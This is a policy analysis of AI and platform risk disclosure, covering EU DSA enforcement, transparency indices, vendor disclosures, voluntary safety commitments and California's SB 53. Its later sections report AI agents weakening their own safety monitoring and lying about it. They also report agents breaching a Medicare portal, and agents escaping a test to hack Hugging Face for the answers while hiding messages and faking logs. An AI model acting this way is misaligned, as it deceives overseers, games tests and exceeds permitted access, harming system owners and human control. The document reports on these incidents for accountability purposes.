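Auditors were much gentler on the risk assessments than on complaint handling. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audits from the first round and found that only X received a negative opinion on assessing or reducing systemic risk. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, the auditors declined to give opinions on these duties. Most of the rest received positive opinions after the auditor confirmed that a risk process existed and that the paperwork matched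 it. A positive opinion therefore doesn't mean the auditor agreed with the company about how dangerous its service was.

One reason is that the law sets no clear standard for a good risk assessment. Under the EU's audit rules, reproduced by Eurlexa, the audited company supplies benchmarks for the audit. Another is a position paper from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. It advises auditors that in many cases they should not judge whether a company has met an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, since the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The advice means that auditors often give no opinion where a regulator already suspects a problem.

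X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but failed to produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this only as a safeguard, when leaving the posts up could itself cause harm.

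X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. FTI was the one auditor that had given X's risk assessment a negative conclusion, and BDO could be expected not to judge it. The DSA allows a company to change its auditor, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence, but the Act gave the Commission no say in the choice. FTI's findings remain public, so readers can at least see what the second audit left out.

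### Researchers' access and the X decision

Without data, outsiders can criticise a vague risk report but can't show that it is wrong. KPMG counted no negative audit opinions on researchers' access to data in the second round, but noted that auditors had tested little and that investigations were under way. On 5 December 2025, days after those audits appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

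The €120 million fine against X was the Commission's first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users about who was behind an account, and that its advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers and civil society groups to study potential threats. X had also obstructed researchers' access to its public data. It had 90 working days to fix the archive and data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

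The decision protects outside research, but X's published risk report and audit don't seem to have prompted it. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first reports came out. The part of the case about X's risk assessment, which FTI had strongly criticized, was still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

### When a risk report becomes evidence

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million, the Commission's first fine over the quality of a company's risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It had also failed to examine properly how its recommender systems and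 paid influencers could spread these products.

To show this, the Commission compared Temu's reports with outside evidence. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu, and a very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. Customs data and information from third parties supported the same conclusion. As in the Cardiff facial recognition case, an organisation's own assessment helped to prove the case against it. But Temu had to give its assessment to the regulator, so the Commission could have brought this case even if the assessment had never been published.

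Meta now faces similar accusations. In April, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) described Meta's assessment of the risks to young children as "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta bans children under 13, but studies from across the EU indicate that roughly 10 to 12 per cent of them use Instagram or Facebook, which contradicts the company's assessment. Civil society groups and child protection experts supported the investigation. In July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) added that Meta had not considered features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and had disregarded information on how long children use the apps at night.

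The third accusation depends on several years of reports. In December 2026, the Commission alleged that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), this suggests that Meta failed to learn from experience. Regular renewals under AI Now's 2018 proposal would have allowed the same kind of comparison, which isn't possible with a single voluntary report like the one on Myanmar.

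All three findings are preliminary, and Meta can contest them. The process is also slow, since the Commission opened the scam investigation in April 2024. Meta has settled one other dispute by making binding commitments to simplify how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives Meta four months from 30 November 2026 to carry them out.

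Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, sees risk assessments "becoming a central enforcement tool". However, fines so far have been uneven across companies. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts the total at €870 million by 9 December 2026, including €550 million from the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. The rest came from fines on X and Temu, so Meta had not yet paid anything.

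### What Meta still decides

Meta can no longer withhold an unwelcome assessment of its European services the way it withheld the India report. It has to write one every year and discuss subjects it might prefer to avoid. Tech Policy Press found that Meta's 2025 report mentions its decision early that year to allow more derogatory language on its platforms. If the assessment had been voluntary, Meta could have left that decision out or written no report.

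But Meta still chooses which evidence to cite, how to rate each risk, which auditor to hire and what to black out initially. The Commission can overrule it afterwards, though so far that has taken years. The DSA covers only risks in the EU, so Meta has kept nearly all of its earlier freedom elsewhere. For example, the law gives the 40 people who spoke to Foley Hoag about India no right to read the firm's report.

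The rules may change. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the DSA has worked and what role outside groups should have in enforcing it. A useful reform would require companies to publish figures that readers can compare from year to year, such as the error rate in a random sample of moderation decisions. This would make it harder for companies to improve a report's layout without improving its content.

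### ChatGPT

The Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules on 31 August 2026 by designating it as a very large online search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT can now search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

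OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess risks including those to users' mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights. If publication takes as long as it did for the first platforms, the public won't see that assessment until 2028.

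It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to the search function, and they expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. Someone who asks ChatGPT to find a nearby clinic is plainly using a search engine, but someone who talks to it all night about suicidal thoughts may not be, and OpenAI could argue that its risk report need not cover such conversations.

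## AI developers and vendors: what they disclose by choice

The public may not see OpenAI's first EU risk report on ChatGPT until 2028. Until then, outsiders rely heavily on what AI developers choose to publish, such as model cards, technical reports and safety policies. Several research teams have measured how much these documents contain, and some have asked developers and vendors why they leave information out.

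### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measurement covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point and concerns a specific piece of information, such as the size of the training data or the risks the company tested for before release. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then correct or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

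In this edition, published in December 2025, the companies averaged 40.7 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. Two smaller companies that sell to businesses, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), came next. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46.

Companies were much more willing to publish information that made them look good. Twelve of the 13 released test results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results when they released the model. Ten disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

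The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company earns the point for publishing a risk test however badly its model did.

### How much of the fall is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, acknowledges that the criteria changed. The set of companies scored also changed, which had a large effect on the average. The table shows approximate averages calculated from the published scores.

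| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Those nine without IBM and Writer | 54 | 39 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | 63 | – |
| The four scored only in 2025 | – | 22 |

The average score of the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 6 points, so roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the overall average comes from scoring different companies. But large gains by IBM and Writer partly offset a steep drop among the other seven. Meta lost 29 points and the French company Mistral lost 37.

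The change in indicators probably explains part of that drop, though it's hard to say how much. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as one that only requires companies to name their five largest data sources of each kind.

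Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write their own report, down from 74 per cent the year before. The researchers had to write reports for six companies that didn't submit one, including Anthropic and Mistral, which both had in 2024. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high, partly because a company can add facts that nobody outside could find. The change in method therefore lowered some scores, but the researchers made it because companies had become less willing to take part.

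Some developers disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, regardless of how disclosure was scored. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much text it had trained its model on, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Several leading developers became more secretive, but the headline figure exaggerates the change across the industry.

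No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of AI models for the German public sector, includes a narrower measure of disclosure. It scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act, and the average was 26.9 points out of 42. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed to comply with the Act, scored highest with 38. The questions and models differ too much from the index's to show whether disclosure improved in 2026.

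### Social impacts

An impact assessment needs information on how a model affects people, including whether it treats groups differently, reveals private data or depends on badly paid work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers and outsiders report on these questions. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders.

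The researchers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail for readers to understand the results properly.

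Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because they scored zero for every topic their release reports left out, while the team searched for outside work on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and some public leaderboards. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a poor evaluation can still score well.

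The trend over time is harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones. Meta described bias tests in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, reporting on environmental costs dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

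Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps in what developers disclose. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by sending it thousands of questions, but that won't reveal how much electricity the training used or what the data labellers earned. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders had published almost nothing on those conditions. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models, so a less popular model may get no independent scrutiny.

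Even where developers publish test results, few readers can check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results. For 98 per cent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, developers had given none of the settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders had given about 17 per cent of them.

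### Why developers don't report

The social impact team also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias got some attention but was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

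Interviewees also gave more innocent reasons, saying that there were no good methods for measuring many social impacts and that some organisations lacked the staff. Emissions depend on where a data centre gets its power, and some cloud companies won't tell their customers where the data centre is. But developers used to report environmental impacts and then stopped, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, though the interviewees had little reason to invent unflattering accounts of their own industry.

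Companies gave the Transparency Index more formal reasons for withholding information. Anthropic replied that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures on computing power could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data.

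Disclosure has real drawbacks, but IBM earned every point for data and computing power and still sells its models. IBM and the other top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask questions because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Ordinary ChatGPT users rarely choose a chatbot based on its training data. Market pressure for disclosure therefore seems to work best when the customers are businesses that bear some of the risk.

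### What vendors tell public buyers

Public agencies also face risks, and in theory they can refuse to buy until a vendor answers their questions. More than 600 US public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, whose AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions for vendors. In practice, vendors have to complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members, but they decide how much to put in each answer.

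In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten in government. Two researchers separately scored the answers as minimal, partial or substantive, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. They also read all the answers question by question to find patterns the scores might miss.

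Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so an agency could not easily repeat the test or compare two products.

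Some vendors answered a different question from the one on the form. One vendor, when asked about performance, reported that its tool cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. That figure is useful to a busy department, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong. If the firm selling the fraud score also reported only the time saved, the city might not learn how many innocent households it would investigate.

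The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition puts many completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, and several vendors treated them as advertisements. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also feared that competitors would learn about their methods from the registry or through public records requests. The coalition checks that forms are complete but not that they are accurate, so a vendor risks very little by answering vaguely.

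Many vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and don't know what data those companies used to train them. When a developer keeps its training data secret, the vendor can't describe it to the city, so the city can't describe it in its impact assessment.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation. One official said a vendor had answered honestly, though imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers advise agencies to ask follow-up questions and to combine the forms with independent audits, trials and testing. This is sensible, but small cities may not have staff who can do it. An agency could also insist on test results before it signs a contract, as the AI Now Institute proposed in 2018, because that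 is when it has the most bargaining power.

The researchers suspect that mandatory self-reports with open questions could have similar weaknesses. New York's bias audit law avoids some of them by specifying how to calculate the result, but employers can still avoid publishing it.

### Promises to the White House

Companies also publish promises. In 2023, leading AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well each company had kept them, based on public information. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored at least 60 per cent.

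Apple's low score may mean that it did little, or that it did more than it disclosed. The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public, and much of the wording was too vague to tell what would count as keeping them.

Outside scoring can still prompt companies to say more. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft, according to Wan and colleagues. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections, some because the researchers had asked. The two groups differ, so the figures are only a rough measure of progress.

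### Safety policies and Anthropic's pause commitment

In the latest comparable scoring, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades depend on both the reviewers' judgement and what companies publish.

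The reviewers found that several companies had published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute adds that the same four companies had gradually abandoned bans on military use.

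In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what its competitors did. The change drew particular criticism because the company presents itself as unusually careful. There is some logic to such a change, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, but this was equally true when Anthropic made the commitments. People who had relied on them had no way to enforce them.

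Critics of the February decision could only complain about it. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, among the signatories, so the statement and the institute's index are not entirely separate judgements.

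Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that hasn't committed to pausing can therefore still slow down, but outsiders can't predict when it will, or object that it broke a promise if it doesn't.

A regulator might have grounds to act against a company that breaks a promise, as Selbst noted of the Federal Trade Commission. The company is probably much safer if it openly withdraws the promise first.

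### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Voluntary disclosure can add the most about incidents inside a company, because these are the hardest thing for outsiders to discover. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, misbehaved. OpenAI described two more cases four days later. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

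Outside researchers could not have found those two cases by testing the public version of a model. Publishing them was also against OpenAI's short-term interests, which makes them more believable than a favourable test score. But readers can't tell how many cases OpenAI left out, or whether 19 is a lot for the number of tasks its agents performed.

The timing was worse, as most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The owner of a breached system needs to know within days, so that it can close the gap and warn anyone affected,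 whereas a general report on what went wrong can wait a few months while a company investigates.

Bad publicity may have had some effect on OpenAI. In September, its controlling foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board, just over a month after reports that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, but also notes that an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add an independent director by late October anyway.

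### Where voluntary disclosure works well

Voluntary disclosure can be quick. The White House obtained companies' commitments in 2023, a year before the EU AI Act became law and two years before its duties on foundation model developers took effect. The Transparency Index also began in 2023, and its researchers could add questions about AI agents and synthetic training data without new legislation. When they first asked companies to write their own reports, in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of nearly 17 indicators each.

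The most open companies also disclose much more than the law requires. Wan and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires foundation model developers to publish little beyond a summary of their training data. Stanford HAI notes that IBM is the only company that gives enough detail for outsiders to recreate its training data, and that it lets outside parties such as auditors see the data itself. IBM also disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, and how it divided the money between data, experiments and training. Anthropic has published an analysis of what people do with its models, based on a million conversations.

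The weakness of voluntary disclosure is that companies can stop disclosing. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, reported its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers also disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably needed the most of it, so the best voluntary reports tend to describe less powerful models.

Legislators can nevertheless copy companies' voluntary practices. Seven of the 13 companies in the index publish thresholds for deciding when a model's risks are too high, and lawmakers in the EU and the United States have since required some developers to set such thresholds. Those developers can still choose weak thresholds.

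## California's SB 53: developers must publish their own risk assessments

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and risk summaries like those they used to release voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

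SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), which reproduces the full text, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fraud score that sends investigators to 600 innocent households falls far below this threshold, so a city would learn very little from a developer's SB 53 reports about the effects on its claimants.

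### What developers publish and what they send to the state

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The table shows what each must produce.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who sees it |
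|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed at least yearly | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
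| Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to legislators, the governor or other agencies |

The developer explains in its framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, and how it protects the model from theft. It applies that method to a particular model in its assessments. The developer must publish a summary of these assessments by the day it releases the model, and can include the summary in a system card.

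Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send the original to any official, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give regulators the full version of their risk reports.

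The public can't use records requests to obtain the summaries of internal use or the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident data.

Employees are another possible source of information. The law bans retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it doesn't protect those who go to a journalist. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other employees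 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but an engineer who stumbles on a problem may not know which rules apply.

### What the law adds to a system card

A developer that publishes a system card voluntarily can leave out a risk or ignore its own policy, usually with no legal consequence. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers.

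The law has an exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exception doesn't cover failing to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own policy could still be liable.

However, the developer decides what the framework promises. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore doesn't stop a company from withdrawing a safety promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitments in February 2026. It could discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises more has more ways to break the law.

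The law also does not require an outside check. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but they can keep the description vague. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI as saying it uses them "when available and feasible". It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise like that.

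Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law against ten principles and finds that it fully aligns with none of them. Some of the principles, such as the handling of intellectual property in training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk. The low mark for accountability is more relevant because it reflects the lack of required audits.

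The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable. It argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to set detailed rules now, so developers should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify it. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports. The argument for flexibility is reasonable, but SB 53 provides for much more disclosure than verification. The state office receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a developer's systems. The Carnegie report itself says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

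### Which models count

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to the post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), these included some models that were more capable than any before them. If the figures match SB 53's way of counting operations, these were not frontier models under the law.

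The law counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on X that Anthropic's figures also include later training, so the models do seem to fall below the threshold.

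Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained just one model above the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that its Mythos and Fable models are above it, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. But most of the duties apply model by model, so the company would not have to publish a risk assessment for a Claude model below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, or report an incident involving it. Any system card for that model would be voluntary, like those in earlier years. The whistleblower rules are broader and cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

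Other training methods could widen the gap. The research group Epoch AI points out that developers now rely heavily on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, and on text that other models generate. SB 53 doesn't say whether the computing power used to produce this training material, which can be substantial, counts towards the smaller model's total. A company could perhaps train a very large model, keep it for internal use and release a smaller copy below the threshold. It would send the state summaries of the large model's risks but publish no risk assessment of the small one.

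Outsiders usually can't check whether a model is above the 10^26 threshold, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model above it, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so the projection may be too high as well. Anyone who accuses a company of failing to publish an assessment may therefore be unable to prove that the law covered the model.

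The revenue test leaves another gap. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could train a frontier model without having to write a framework or assess catastrophic risk. It would only have to publish the basic facts when it released the model.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify them. One possible replacement is in SB 27, a bill introduced that December to slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Applied to SB 53, a spending test would cover well-funded companies with no revenue. Covering more of the Claude releases would also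 require a lower computing threshold for individual models.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The law's first public test came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The watchdog said the framework required safeguards for such models against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

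OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

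The dispute shows why it matters who writes the framework. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose the tests used to decide whether it applied. A court could reject that interpretation, but without the internal test results, outsiders can't determine whether the model had the disputed ability.

The watchdog's September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a new framework for SB 53, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

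OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, and it described the May document as explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the watchdog points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results. On the published evidence, this looks like a breach, provided the models used enough computing power for the law to apply.

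Publication let anyone compare the promise with the system cards and see that the tiers were missing, as supporters hope it will. But only the attorney general can sue under the law's penalty clause, and the office would not confirm or deny an investigation after the February complaint.

### The hack that no one had to report

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

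At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

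Agents that fake their logs seem to meet most of that definition, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not deception. It is harder to tell whether catastrophic risk increased, and the developer is the first to judge that, when it decides whether to file a report. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computers, however small the damage. It would also warn officials before anyone gets hurt.

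The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and the outside investigators it let in. Within weeks, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that his office later subpoenaed the company. The subpoena may give officials documents that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to send them. Separately, 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

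As of early December, Bonta doesn't seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53. It is also hard to say how many developers have complied, because the law doesn't require the state to list the companies it covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York, Illinois and the EU

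New York's RAISE Act originally offered officials more access. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and state homeland security officials request a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

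Illinois has gone further on verification. Charnock and colleagues note that its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Such an audit could have caught OpenAI's missing risk tiers, but it might not catch a weak framework, because the developer would still choose the promises that the auditor checks.

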